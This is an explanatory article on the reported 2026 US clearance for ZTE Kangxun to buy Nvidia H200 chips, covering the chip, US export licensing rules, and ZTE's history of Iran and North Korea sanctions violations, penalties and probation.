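# The US approval for ZTE to buy Nvidia H200 AI chips (July 2026)

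## The H200 chip, US export licences and ZTE

On 14 July 2026 Reuters reported that the United States had cleared ZTE Kangxun Telecom to buy the H200, an AI chip from Nvidia. ZTE Kangxun is the purchasing and manufacturing arm of ZTE, a large Chinese maker of telecom equipment that US export penalties nearly put out of business in 2018. Reuters relied on documents and two unnamed sources, according to the version of its story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

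### The chip

Nvidia began shipping the H200, a chip that does the arithmetic behind large AI models, in 2024. Companies install it in data-centre servers, usually in groups of four or eight, and use it both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model gives useful output. Running the finished model, known as inference, happens every time someone asks it a question.

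NVIDIA lists 141 gigabytes of memory for the H200 and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, which is the rate at which the chip moves data in and out of that memory. Both figures matter for inference because a language model writes its answer in small pieces of text, and in the simplest kind of model the chip has to read all the weights for each piece. Reading 141 gigabytes takes about 29 milliseconds, so a single conversation with a model of that size could not run faster than about 34 pieces a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. A server can, however, answer many users each time the chip reads the weights.

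The memory is also the main improvement over the H100, the H200's predecessor in the same Hopper generation. The H200 has nearly twice the memory capacity and 1.4 times the bandwidth. In Nvidia's own test, it ran Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Part of that gain comes from batch size, because the H200 handled 32 requests at a time and the H100 eight, though allowing larger batches is much of the purpose of the extra memory.

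Nvidia's headline figure for the H200's computing power is 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. This assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip zero weights when half the weights are zero in a regular pattern. Lenovo Press, the technical publishing arm of the server maker Lenovo, lists both this figure and the one without sparsity, 1,979 trillion, which engineers call the dense figure. The dense figure is the more useful one for most readers.

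US export rules grade chips by total processing performance, or TPP, and for this purpose the dense figure is the right one:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by the bit length stops a seller from changing the score by quoting a different precision. At 16 bits the H200 does about half as many operations, 990 trillion a second, and 990 × 16 is 15,840, the same score apart from rounding. Using Nvidia's headline number would give 31,664, twice the correct score. The H200 NVL, a lower-power version, scores about 13,400.

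Two other Nvidia products often come up in arguments about China. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, but Nvidia sharply reduced its computing power so that it could sell the chip in China under earlier US limits. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and its data-centre chips are much more powerful than the H200. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* therefore calls the H200 a "last-gen" chip, while Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* calls it Nvidia's "second-best" processor. Both descriptions are fair, and people who favour the sales tend to prefer the first.

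### How an export licence works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and decides licence applications. It controls AI chips such as the H200 under an entry numbered 3A090, which it rewrote and simplified in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). To send such a chip to China, a seller needs an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to named parties, usually with conditions.

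Under *Part 748* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, which covers applications, only a person in the United States may apply to export goods from there, and normally the exporter must do it. A foreign buyer can appoint a US agent to apply, and a foreign company may apply for itself when the goods are moving between two countries outside the United States. News stories that say a Chinese firm "won approval to buy" are therefore using inaccurate shorthand for permission that the exporter normally seeks. The permission covers a particular sale, so ZTE does not acquire a general right to buy H200s from any seller.

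The applicant must disclose the name and address of every party to the deal. The rules distinguish the purchaser, who makes the contract, from the intermediate consignee, who handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee, who receives them, and the end-user, who uses them. One company may fill several of these roles. For AI chips, the applicant must also state the combined TPP of the chips in each item, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. For a server with eight H200s, that would be 126,656.

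For any computer that needs a US licence to go to China, the seller must also obtain an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. BIS may approve the application before the statement arrives, but the seller may not ship until it has a copy.

The policy BIS uses to review an application depends on the item. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits. Since January 2026, case-by-case review has applied to sales to China of chips below set limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, including the H200.

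The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* requires the bureau (BIS) to act on a licence application or pass it to other departments within nine days of registering it. BIS considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State have the right to review any application, and a department that receives one has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give its legal grounds. If a department does not answer in time, BIS may treat it as having no objection.

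When departments disagree about an application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes by majority. A department can then appeal to a review board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the president. The rules give BIS 90 days to settle an application or send it to the president. The clock can stop while BIS questions the applicant, negotiates conditions or checks on a buyer abroad, so a contested case can take longer.

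The resulting licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and for physical goods it caps the quantity and the dollar value. The seller may exceed the value by up to 10%, but not the quantity. The licence generally lasts four years. The licence holder must tell the other parties in writing which conditions bind them, and it remains responsible for the rest. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and can order back a shipment already on its way.

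A licence does not oblige anyone to trade, and a seller can hold one for four years without shipping anything. The Commerce Department keeps licence information confidential unless the Secretary or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security approves its release, which is why the ZTE approval became public through a news agency's sources rather than a government notice.

### The Entity List, denial orders and the Pentagon's list

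Accounts of ZTE's troubles often run together several US measures that have quite different effects on a seller.

The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. BIS added ZTE and ZTE Kangxun in March 2016, and the licence requirement then covered every item subject to US export rules, not just sensitive technology, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Adds Four ZTE Entities to the Entity List*. It also applied when a listed company was only the purchaser. Sellers could still apply for a licence and might get one. The interagency committee that controls the list adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry, according to the Federal Register (2016), so one department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

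A denial order is much harsher. It bars a party from any trade in items subject to US export rules, and sellers cannot overcome it by applying for an ordinary licence. BIS uses denial orders mainly to punish violations, but it can also suspend one on probation and activate it if the company breaks the terms. A denial order nearly closed ZTE. Caixin Global's *ZTE Sanctioned* records a seven-year ban, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) directed at both the parent company and ZTE Kangxun. A manufacturer that builds its products around American components can tolerate the delays of a licensing requirement, but it cannot last long without the components.

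The Defense Department keeps a separate list of companies it links to China's military, under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act. A listing does not itself ban exports, and BIS can license sales to a listed company. The listing may still count against the buyer, because the Defense Department also reviews export licence applications and can recommend refusal.

A company can be under any of these measures without the others, and coming off one does not automatically affect the rest. Even a company under none of them cannot receive an H200 in China without a licence, because the 3A090 control applies to the chip wherever it goes, regardless of the company's record.

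### ZTE and ZTE Kangxun

ZTE was founded in 1985 and is based in Shenzhen, with shares listed there and in Hong Kong. Its revenue in 2025 was 133.9 billion yuan, nearly $20 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate, and it spent about 17% of that on research and development. Its largest business is selling network equipment, such as mobile base stations and optical transmission gear, to telephone and internet carriers, but revenue from government and corporate customers doubled in 2025. Phones and other devices for homes and individuals brought in about a quarter of revenue.

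ZTE has been trying to expand beyond supplying networks. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the chair, Fang Rong, described a strategy of "connectivity + computing", with networks as the anchor and computing as the new source of growth. Computing means servers, storage and data-centre equipment, much of it for AI. The shift has been expensive so far. In the first half of 2026, revenue rose 9% to 78 billion yuan but net profit fell 46% to 2.75 billion, according to ZTE's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026). ZTE also plans wider use of computing chips it designs itself, and of "SuperPOD" systems, in which many AI processors work together as one large machine. It would therefore be an unusual customer for Nvidia, buying the American chip while selling Chinese customers an alternative.

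ZTE's ownership is partly state-linked, and it takes some arithmetic to see how far. Its largest shareholder is a holding company called Zhongxingxin, with 20.09% of the shares. Zhongxingxin in turn has four owners:

| Owner of Zhongxingxin | Type | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongxing WXT | Private company; ZTE's founder, Hou Weigui, is its legal representative | 49% |
| Xi'an Microelectronics | State research institute | 34% |
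| Aerospace Guangyu | State-owned company | 14.5% |
| Guoxing Ruike | Investment partnership | 2.5% |

The two state bodies together hold 48.5% of Zhongxingxin, slightly less than the private company's 49%. This gives them an indirect stake of a little under 10% in ZTE, although Zhongxingxin votes its whole 20% as a block. ZTE says nobody ultimately controls it, because no owner of Zhongxingxin has a majority and the owners have no agreement to vote together.

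That description is reasonable on the percentages, but the state connection is not trivial. Xi'an Microelectronics designs and makes integrated circuits and computers, and it belongs to the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the state group that builds China's space rockets and many of its missiles. ZTE's own filings list that group with an interest in 20.05% of the company. This is higher than the 10% above because Hong Kong's disclosure rules attribute a holding company's entire stake to anyone with at least a third of its votes. The private company is therefore listed with the same 20.05%. People can cite the same page to call ZTE either a state aerospace affiliate or a mixed-ownership public company.

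ZTE directly owns all of ZTE Kangxun, which is also in Shenzhen, and classes it as a manufacturing subsidiary. In an export-compliance statement, ZTE Kangxun (2025) described its main business as buying raw materials and making semi-finished products for ZTE, including assembled circuit boards. Parts therefore enter the group through ZTE Kangxun. It had the same function in the Iran affair that led to ZTE's penalties. Steptoe (2016) noted that ZTE Kangxun was assigned in internal papers to buy controlled US items to pass to an intermediary.

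ZTE Kangxun's role as a purchasing arm also affects how to read the 2026 approval. A licence application would naturally name it as the purchaser, whoever is going to use the goods. An H200 that it buys could go into one of ZTE's own data centres or into a server that ZTE sells to someone else, and these are different risks for US officials. The application has to identify the end-user, but it is confidential.

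## ZTE's export violations and penalties, 2010 to 2018

ZTE's trouble with US authorities began with two contracts for telephone networks in Iran. The networks needed American routers, processors, servers and software, which US law barred anyone from sending to Iran without a licence. ZTE knew it would almost certainly not get a licence, but it sent the equipment and software anyway from January 2010 to January 2016, with a break of about two years. It also repeatedly lied to US investigators during the investigation. ZTE admitted these facts in March 2017, both in a settlement with BIS and in a guilty plea.

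### Two contracts in Iran

In November 2010 ZTE signed a contract with Tamin, later called Rightel, to help build a new Iranian mobile network. ZTE had part of a project worth nearly $2 billion in total, and Tamin's first order came to about $165 million. In December ZTE signed a second contract, worth about $130 million, with the Telecommunications Company of Iran (TCI), which ran the country's landlines and was its largest internet provider. The TCI contract included a surveillance system for law enforcement.

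The U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Resume*, the statement of facts that ZTE signed with its plea, identifies the customers only as Iran Company A and Iran Company B. The Bureau of Industry and Security named them in the charges attached to its March 2017 *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*. The bureau also noted that a consortium owned or controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of the armed forces, held most of the Telecommunication Company of Iran (TCI).

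The American goods were a modest part of the contracts by value, but the networks could not work without them. According to ZTE's *Settlement Agreement* with OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces US sanctions, many of the items had no suitable foreign substitute, and the Iranian customers wanted American equipment even where they did not strictly need it. TCI and ZTE later amended their contract to include more American items and fewer of ZTE's own at the same price.

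Some of the shipments contained only a few dollars' worth of American parts. One, in July 2011, had a 907-page packing list and included nearly $4 million of American goods, about two thirds of the shipment's total value.

US agencies give different totals for the American goods that reached Iran. The Justice Department's total is about $32.2 million, from 185 shipments to TCI and Tamin alone. The Treasury's, in OFAC's *Enforcement Information for March 7, 2017* (2017), is $39.6 million, from 251 transactions. OFAC's settlement refers to contracts with "numerous" Iranian companies, so its total probably covers more companies than the Justice Department's.

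### Isolation companies and internal memos

ZTE's first plan was to supply the American goods under another company's name, so that on paper the other company would be the one breaking US law. ZTE called such a company an "isolation company". It used Beijing 8-Star, a trading company that two ZTE employees had registered in 2009 as a side business. ZTE invested in 8-Star, took control of it and made it a party to both Iranian contracts, responsible for "relevant third-party equipment", which mostly meant the American parts.

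This plan failed because suppliers did not want to deal with a company that had no credit record or trading history. ZTE then split the work so that ZTE Kangxun would buy the American goods, ZTE itself would ship the sensitive ones, and 8-Star would ship the rest. ZTE reasoned that customs officers were less likely to stop containers from a well-known manufacturer than from an unknown trader. ZTE ended up shipping most of the American goods itself.

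ZTE staff hid American items between foreign ones in case an officer opened a container, and left the American items off the customs declarations. They then checked each shipment a second time. OFAC found that 8-Star also sent Iran foreign-made goods of the same value as the American goods hidden in ZTE's containers, so that the trade would appear to match the contracts.

The American suppliers had little chance of noticing that their components were going to Iran. ZTE bought in bulk, weekly or monthly, for all its projects worldwide, and took what it needed for Iran from its general stock, so the orders would have looked normal and not mentioned Iran.

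ZTE's managers described much of this in internal documents. In October 2010 staff circulated a "highly confidential" memo that listed the US embargo as one of the main risks of the Iranian projects and told employees to order recognisable American brands in batches under other clients' names. A later paper, marked top secret, used "YL" as a code for Iran and compared two models for doing business there. In the "semi-detached" model, ZTE would still visibly trade with Iran, but only in goods that the US did not control. In the "detached" model, ZTE would use layers of intermediaries so that it had no visible trade with Iran. The paper criticised ZTE for not following even the semi-detached model, because it was exporting controlled goods to Iran directly.

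The most damaging document was a report by ZTE's legal department, which four senior executives, including the chief executive, had signed by 2 September 2011. The lawyers explained that ZTE needed US licences to re-export American goods to Iran, Sudan, North Korea, Syria and Cuba. They warned of large fines, prison for senior managers and a ban on buying American products, and cited Chinese companies that had already been penalised. They then proposed better isolation companies to distance ZTE from the exports. ZTE's response plan assigned more than 70 named employees from over 20 departments to committees, with a bonus pool of 400,000 yuan (about $64,000) for completing the work.

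It is therefore hard to argue that ZTE misunderstood US law or that a few salespeople acted alone. ZTE also had earlier warnings. According to OFAC, ZTE's own papers described export-control "crises" in which an American company discovered in 2005 that ZTE was using that company's goods in sanctioned countries, and Hong Kong port authorities seized ZTE shipments on four occasions.

### Starting again under investigation

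In March 2012 Reuters reported on ZTE's business with TCI, including the 907-page packing list. BIS sent ZTE's US subsidiary a subpoena, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began a criminal investigation. ZTE kept shipping until May. That summer it made employees who had worked on the Iranian sales sign secrecy agreements, with a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for breaking them.

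During the pause in shipments, ZTE's Iranian office was under pressure from its customers, and in mid-2013 a group of executives and company lawyers went to Tehran to decide what to do. The lawyers came back opposed to resuming shipments. In November 2013, the chief executive chaired a meeting at which senior managers decided to resume them, because they feared penalties under the Iranian contracts and the loss of bank guarantees.

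This time ZTE chose a stronger intermediary, Far East Cable, a large manufacturer with an established export business. BIS and the Justice Department referred to it as Chinese Company A, and OFAC identified it by name. ZTE and Far East Cable signed an agreement that looked like an ordinary sale inside China and required Far East Cable to obey US export law. Far East Cable then signed its own contracts with TCI and Tamin, collected the goods from ZTE's warehouse and shipped them to Iran.

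ZTE prepared 34 such shipments, containing about $9 million of American goods. It removed its logo from boxes and letters, left the Iranian customers' names out of its sales system and changed its code for Iran from "YL" to "Qatar". BIS did not bring its own case against Far East Cable until 2022, when it charged the company with 18 violations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Charges Chinese Company With Export Violations, Aiding ZTE* (2022).

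Meanwhile, from August 2014, ZTE's outside lawyers told federal agents at a series of meetings that the company had left Iran. The lawyers believed this, but senior ZTE managers had approved the statements knowing they were false. In July 2015 one of ZTE's in-house lawyers told the FBI and the Justice Department that ZTE was obeying US law, a statement that later led to one of the criminal charges.

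ZTE's outside lawyers had also hired a forensic accounting firm to search the company's records, and were passing its findings to the government. In January 2016 the lawyers asked ZTE to give the firm wider access to its systems. ZTE's chief executive told managers to hide everything about Iranian business after March 2012, and a team of 13 employees removed it from the databases. ZTE set the team's email accounts to delete their contents every night. The lawyers then gave the Justice Department false sales figures twice, on 8 January and 18 March 2016. ZTE did not allow them to correct the record until 6 April.

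### The North Korean shipments

Between February 2010 and June 2015, ZTE also made 283 shipments of telecom equipment containing US-controlled parts to Korea Posts and Telecommunications, a North Korean state company. ZTE handed over the equipment at its facilities in China, knowing that the buyer's staff or agents would drive it across the border. BIS did not state the value of the goods.

The criminal case against ZTE and its settlement with the Treasury were both about Iran. News reports often say that ZTE also pleaded guilty to selling to North Korea, but it admitted those violations in a civil settlement with BIS. ZTE admitted 380 violations in that settlement: one conspiracy to evade the Iran embargo, the 283 shipments to North Korea, and 96 acts of evasion, such as lying to investigators and destroying records.

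### The Entity List entry of March 2016

BIS first acted publicly on 8 March 2016, a month before ZTE admitted the cover-up. It put four companies on the Entity List: ZTE, ZTE Kangxun, Beijing 8-Star and ZTE's Iranian subsidiary, ZTE Parsian. The law firm Jones Day's *U.S. Restricts Exports and Reexports to ZTE* (2016) notes that BIS based the decision on two of ZTE's internal documents. The listing meant that sellers needed a licence to supply any of the four, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial.

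The restrictions on ZTE and ZTE Kangxun lasted 16 days. On 24 March BIS issued a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that sellers could use without applying individually. It restored the rules that had applied to both companies on 7 March, so sellers needed an individual licence only if they had needed one then. BIS renewed the general licence several times, finally to 29 March 2017. It did not cover 8-Star or ZTE Parsian, which remained under the full restrictions (JD Supra, *Continuation of ZTE General License Until March 29, 2017*).

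BIS had made renewal depend on ZTE's cooperation. It could restore the ban by letting a licence expire, an arrangement that gave ZTE a strong reason to settle and did little immediate harm to its American suppliers. But BIS issued the first licence only six days after ZTE's lawyers presented the second set of false figures. BIS later included this in its charges, saying that the evasion had helped ZTE start receiving American goods again.

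### The guilty plea and the $1.19 billion

ZTE settled with three US agencies on 7 March 2017. It pleaded guilty in Dallas on 22 March to conspiring to export illegally to Iran, obstructing justice and making a false statement to federal investigators. BIS approved its own settlement the next day. On 29 March it removed ZTE and ZTE Kangxun from the Entity List and added ZTE's former chief executive, Shi Lirong.

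The penalties came to $1.19 billion in total:

| Agency | Penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Civil penalty, payable | $361,000,000 |
| BIS | Civil penalty, suspended | $300,000,000 |
| Justice Department | Criminal fine | $286,992,532 |
| Justice Department | Forfeiture | $143,496,266 |
| Treasury (OFAC) | Civil penalty | $100,871,266 |
| **Total** | | **$1,192,360,064** |

BIS suspended $300 million of this total for seven years and would have cancelled it if ZTE had kept to the terms. The amount due was therefore $892 million, more than 22 times the Treasury's figure for the value of the American goods.

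ZTE's criminal fine was exactly twice the amount it forfeited as proceeds of the crime, and the law allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence. OFAC's penalty was exactly 95% of the legal maximum. OFAC gave ZTE some credit for cooperating after March 2016, but called the case egregious and found that ZTE's compliance programme had been either non-existent or unenforced.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, ZTE also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor, and the four executives who had signed the 2011 report had to leave the company. The most important term in the BIS settlement was a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE commit no further violations and answer the agency's questions truthfully.

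### The letters about discipline

ZTE broke that condition within four months, over a matter that seems minor compared with the original offences. In November 2016, while still negotiating, it had written to the US government that it had disciplined some of the employees involved in the scheme and would soon discipline others. In July 2017 it wrote again to say that it had carried out the measures against nine named people. Together the letters covered 39 employees. The promised measures included letters of reprimand and cuts of 30% to 50% in bonuses for 2016.

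In February 2018 BIS asked for evidence, including what each person had earned. ZTE said it then discovered that it had not disciplined the employees as it had described. It sent the letters of reprimand about a month after BIS's request, and all but one of these employees had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE's lawyers admitted the false statements by telephone on 6 March. A week later, BIS gave notice that it proposed to activate the suspended penalties.

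ZTE's main defence was that deliberate deception would have made no sense, because the company would have been risking a $300 million fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. It asked BIS to wait for the results of an internal investigation. The defence is somewhat plausible, because carelessness or a manager protecting colleagues could explain the facts at least as well as a decision by top management.

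BIS was not persuaded. In its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), Richard Majauskas, the official in charge of export enforcement, replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the case, including resuming shipments to Iran while under investigation. He added that ZTE's motive did not matter because the statements were false either way. Nearly all the people in the July letter were employees whom US agents had wanted to interview, and three had belonged to the team that deleted the Iranian records. Majauskas also considered activating only the $300 million fine, but concluded that it was unlikely to make ZTE truthful when paying $892 million had not.

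He signed the order on 15 April 2018. It applied immediately to ZTE and ZTE Kangxun and was to run until 13 March 2025. ZTE (2018) responded that BIS was punishing it for late reprimands and bonus cuts, and said it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and trained more than 65,000 employees. This response covers the missing discipline but omits the false letters, which were the basis of the order. The settlement relied heavily on ZTE's own reports, so BIS had good reason to treat a false one as serious. That doesn't settle whether the heaviest available penalty was justified, since BIS could legally have chosen a shorter or partial ban.

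### Why the ban stopped ZTE

On 9 May 2018, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE told investors that its main operating activities had ceased.

The law-firm site International Trade Insights cites an estimate that American companies supplied 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's products. That percentage understates ZTE's dependence on American suppliers, because ZTE could not sell a phone or base station with a quarter of its parts missing. Many of ZTE's smartphones used processors from the American company Qualcomm and ran Google's Android software. Even where another supplier existed, replacing a main processor meant redesigning the circuit board, rewriting the software that controls it and testing the result with each carrier, and ZTE could do none of these in a few weeks.

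The ban also prohibited anyone from helping ZTE obtain items subject to US export rules, financing such a purchase, or installing, repairing or modifying American equipment that ZTE already had. A company that maintains telephone networks has promised its customers to keep their equipment running, so losing software updates and technical support is nearly as serious as losing chips.

ZTE's lawyers had warned its executives of this situation in writing in 2011, and the temporary licence had spared the company from it in 2016.

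### Trump's intervention and the June 2018 settlement

On 13 May President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because too many Chinese jobs were being lost. The next day he added that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and he linked the ban to the trade deal he was negotiating with China. The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, had described the ban as a law enforcement matter, separate from trade. Members of Congress from both parties objected that Trump was bargaining with a penalty for breaking the law.

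On 7 June 2018, ZTE and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed a *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, which replaced their 2017 agreement. It required ZTE to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow at an American bank, which BIS could take if ZTE broke the terms. It also cancelled the $300 million suspended penalty from 2017. ZTE's payments in 2017 and 2018 came to about $1.89 billion, not counting the $400 million in escrow.

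The agreement also gave ZTE 30 days to replace the entire boards of ZTE and ZTE Kangxun and to dismiss all leaders at or above the rank of senior vice president, along with any other executive responsible for the misconduct. BIS would choose a special compliance coordinator, paid by ZTE, to work inside the company for ten years with at least six staff. The coordinator would report equally to ZTE's leadership and to BIS and would have access to the company's staff, records and systems.

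Under the 2017 settlement, US officials who wanted to check how ZTE was using American goods in China had to work through an arrangement with the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. The 2018 agreement removed that requirement for transactions after 2 March 2017. The agreement also required ZTE to give BIS details of any Chinese government ownership and to publish the US export classification of every controlled item it sold.

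The agreement also contained a new suspended denial order, which lasts ten years, until June 2028. If ZTE breaks the terms, BIS can activate the order and ZTE cannot appeal. BIS can also revoke any export licence in which ZTE has an interest.

The settlement is hard to reconcile with what BIS wrote in April, when Majauskas doubted that paying more money would reform ZTE. BIS had already seen ZTE's arguments when it imposed the ban, and the main change between April and June was in the president's position. The settlement's defenders could still reasonably argue that the coordinator and the new management mattered more than the money, and that a bankrupt ZTE would not have paid or reported anything.

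BIS ended the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had paid the $1 billion and set up the escrow account. The Senate had tried to prevent this on 18 June, when it passed its version of the annual defence bill by 85 votes to 10 with a bipartisan amendment that would have restored the penalties. The House version had no such provision, the White House lobbied against the amendment, and negotiators from the two chambers dropped it in July. The law that Trump signed in August instead restricted federal agencies' purchases of equipment from ZTE and its larger rival Huawei. American companies could still sell to both under the normal export rules.

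### ZTE Kangxun's part

ZTE Kangxun, the unit that Reuters reported in 2026 had clearance to buy H200s, was a named party at nearly every stage:

| Date | Action | Was ZTE Kangxun named? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Entity List entry | Yes |
| March 2016 | Temporary general licence | Yes |
| March 2017 | BIS charges and settlement | Yes |
| March 2017 | Treasury settlement | Yes |
| March 2017 | Criminal plea | No, only ZTE Corporation |
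| April 2018 | Denial order | Yes |
| June 2018 | New settlement and suspended denial order | Yes |
| July 2018 | End of the April denial order | Yes |

ZTE Corporation is the only defendant in the plea agreement, although one law-firm note on JD Supra incorrectly states that ZTE Kangxun also pleaded guilty. The Justice Department also promised not to charge ZTE's subsidiaries over the same conduct. ZTE Kangxun therefore has no conviction from this case, but it admitted all 380 violations in the civil settlement, which its chairman signed.

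ZTE Kangxun's own part is less clear. The Justice Department described a plan in which ZTE Kangxun would buy American goods and resell them to 8-Star for export. BIS described the later version, in which ZTE Kangxun bought the goods and its parent shipped them. Neither agency separated ZTE Kangxun's purchases from the rest of the group's or accused it of designing the scheme, and BIS held it and its parent jointly liable for everything. Its role was to look like an ordinary buyer, placing orders that did not show American suppliers where the goods would end up.

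## ZTE's standing with US authorities, 2018 to 2026

ZTE was still on probation with BIS in July 2026, when Reuters reported that ZTE Kangxun had clearance to buy H200s. The denial order that BIS suspended in 2018 had almost two years left. A separate criminal probation had ended in 2022, but the Justice Department was investigating ZTE for bribery abroad. Other federal rules kept ZTE's new equipment out of the US market.

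### The suspended denial order

The BIS probation lasts ten years from the order that put the 2018 settlement into effect. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *ZTE Update* (2018), counted ZTE's payment deadlines from 8 June 2018, so the probation ends in early June 2028.

Under its agreement with the Bureau of Industry and Security, ZTE has to meet these conditions throughout:

- leave the $400 million in escrow
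- commit no further violation of US export rules, or of any licence or order under them
- submit its audits and reports in full and on time
- keep the records that the rules require in the United States, or make them fully accessible from there
- comply with its 2017 plea agreement, its criminal sentence and its Treasury settlement

BIS can activate the denial order if ZTE breaks any of these conditions, and the agreement sets no minimum for how serious the breach must be. The condition about licences matters most for the H200. If ZTE passed a chip to a customer the licence did not cover, it would risk its access to all American goods, not just Nvidia's chips.

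Instead of activating the order, BIS can take some or all of the escrow money or change the terms of the suspension. If BIS activates the order, a full ten-year ban starts on the day it determines that ZTE failed to comply, so a breach in the last month of the probation could leave ZTE banned until 2038. ZTE would first get notice and a chance to respond, as it did in 2018. BIS restated the main terms in its July 2018 order ending the earlier ban.

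If the order were active, ZTE could not buy H200s, even under another company's licence. While the order is suspended, ZTE can again take part in transactions involving American exports, as Wilson Sonsini told clients after the ban ended.

A standard four-year export licence issued in 2026 could outlast ZTE's probation by about two years. The licence's conditions would still apply after the probation ends in June 2028, but the suspended ban would have lapsed and the outside supervision would have ended.

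### The compliance coordinator

BIS appointed Roscoe C. Howard Jr., a former US attorney for Washington, DC, as ZTE's special compliance coordinator to carry out that supervision. He was still in the post in 2026. In its compliance statement *Management Commitment* (2026), ZTE told employees to expect audits and monitoring by Howard, including unannounced visits.

The coordinator reports at least twice a year on whether ZTE and its subsidiaries worldwide are following US export rules and the 2018 agreement. If he finds credible evidence of an unlawful transaction that ZTE has not reported, he must tell BIS promptly. He also carries out the last six of the agreement's nine audits. With each report, ZTE's chief executive and chief legal officer must certify, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the company is complying.

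Several terms protect the coordinator's independence. ZTE cannot dismiss him. It can object to demands it thinks are ineffective or too burdensome, but BIS makes the final decision. He is not ZTE's lawyer, so ZTE cannot claim legal privilege over his work. ZTE also may not hire him or his staff until five years after the order ends.

This improves on the arrangement that failed between 2014 and 2016, when ZTE's outside lawyers passed on to US agents whatever the company's managers told them. It still has gaps, because ZTE can withhold information from BIS as a Chinese state secret if it describes each document and confirms that it has asked the Chinese government for permission to release it. In addition, the coordinator checks only compliance with US export law, not whether a sale was wise. If ZTE used H200s for something that worried the Pentagon but that the licence allowed, he would have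 no violation to report.

The 2018 agreement exempted checks on ZTE from the usual arrangement with the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. On paper, this gives BIS a stronger right to check for H200s at ZTE than at other Chinese buyers, but its inspectors would still need China to let them into the country.

### The end of the criminal probation

ZTE's probation in the criminal case ended on 22 March 2022. The court had lengthened it from three years to five.

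In March 2021 a court unsealed an indictment against a former ZTE research director and a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Prosecutors alleged that, from at least 2014 through 2018, the two had conspired to use university-sponsored exchange-visitor visas to bring Chinese nationals to the United States to do research at ZTE. ZTE was not a defendant, according to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*. But part of the alleged conspiracy fell within ZTE's probation, and Judge Ed Kinkeade, who was supervising the probation in Texas, considered whether the alleged fraud violated its terms. He held a hearing on 14 March 2022, about a week before the probation was due to end, according to Torres Trade Law's *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close*.

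On the final day of ZTE's probation, Kinkeade found the allegations of conspiracy to commit visa fraud to be true and held ZTE legally responsible for its former director's conduct. But he took no further action because ZTE had already served the maximum probation for a felony, as China Economic Review's *ZTE probation set to end after US judge ruling* explains. The court-appointed monitor's work also ended, leaving only the BIS coordinator.

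The judge found that ZTE had breached its probation, so the ruling did not clear the company. The finding was not a conviction, because a judge can find a breach of probation on weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict. The case against the two men was still pending in Atlanta.

The ruling left ZTE's 2018 settlement with the Commerce Department in force (BusinessWorld, *China's ZTE exits probation after U.S. court ruling*, 2022). The settlement required ZTE to comply with its plea agreement and sentence, so the ruling arguably gave BIS a reason to act under it. Six days after the ruling, Senator Marco Rubio (2022) wrote to the Commerce and Justice departments, citing the visa case and noting that Kinkeade had seemed unconvinced that ZTE was serious about reform. BIS left the denial order suspended. Rubio became Secretary of State in 2025, which put him in charge of one of the departments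 with a right to review export licence applications.

### Restrictions on ZTE's products

US authorities have been much stricter about what ZTE sells in the United States than about what it buys there. Section 889 of the August 2018 defence law bans federal agencies from buying ZTE's telecom equipment. It also generally prohibits them from contracting with companies that rely on that equipment, even for unrelated work. Because of the ban, several public universities keep lists of ZTE's affiliates to avoid dealing with them by accident, and some universities, including Georgia Tech, publish lists of prohibited suppliers.

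On 30 June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone and internet networks, designated ZTE and Huawei as threats to national security. Carriers could no longer buy or maintain ZTE equipment with money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises service in places such as rural areas, but they could still buy it with their own money.

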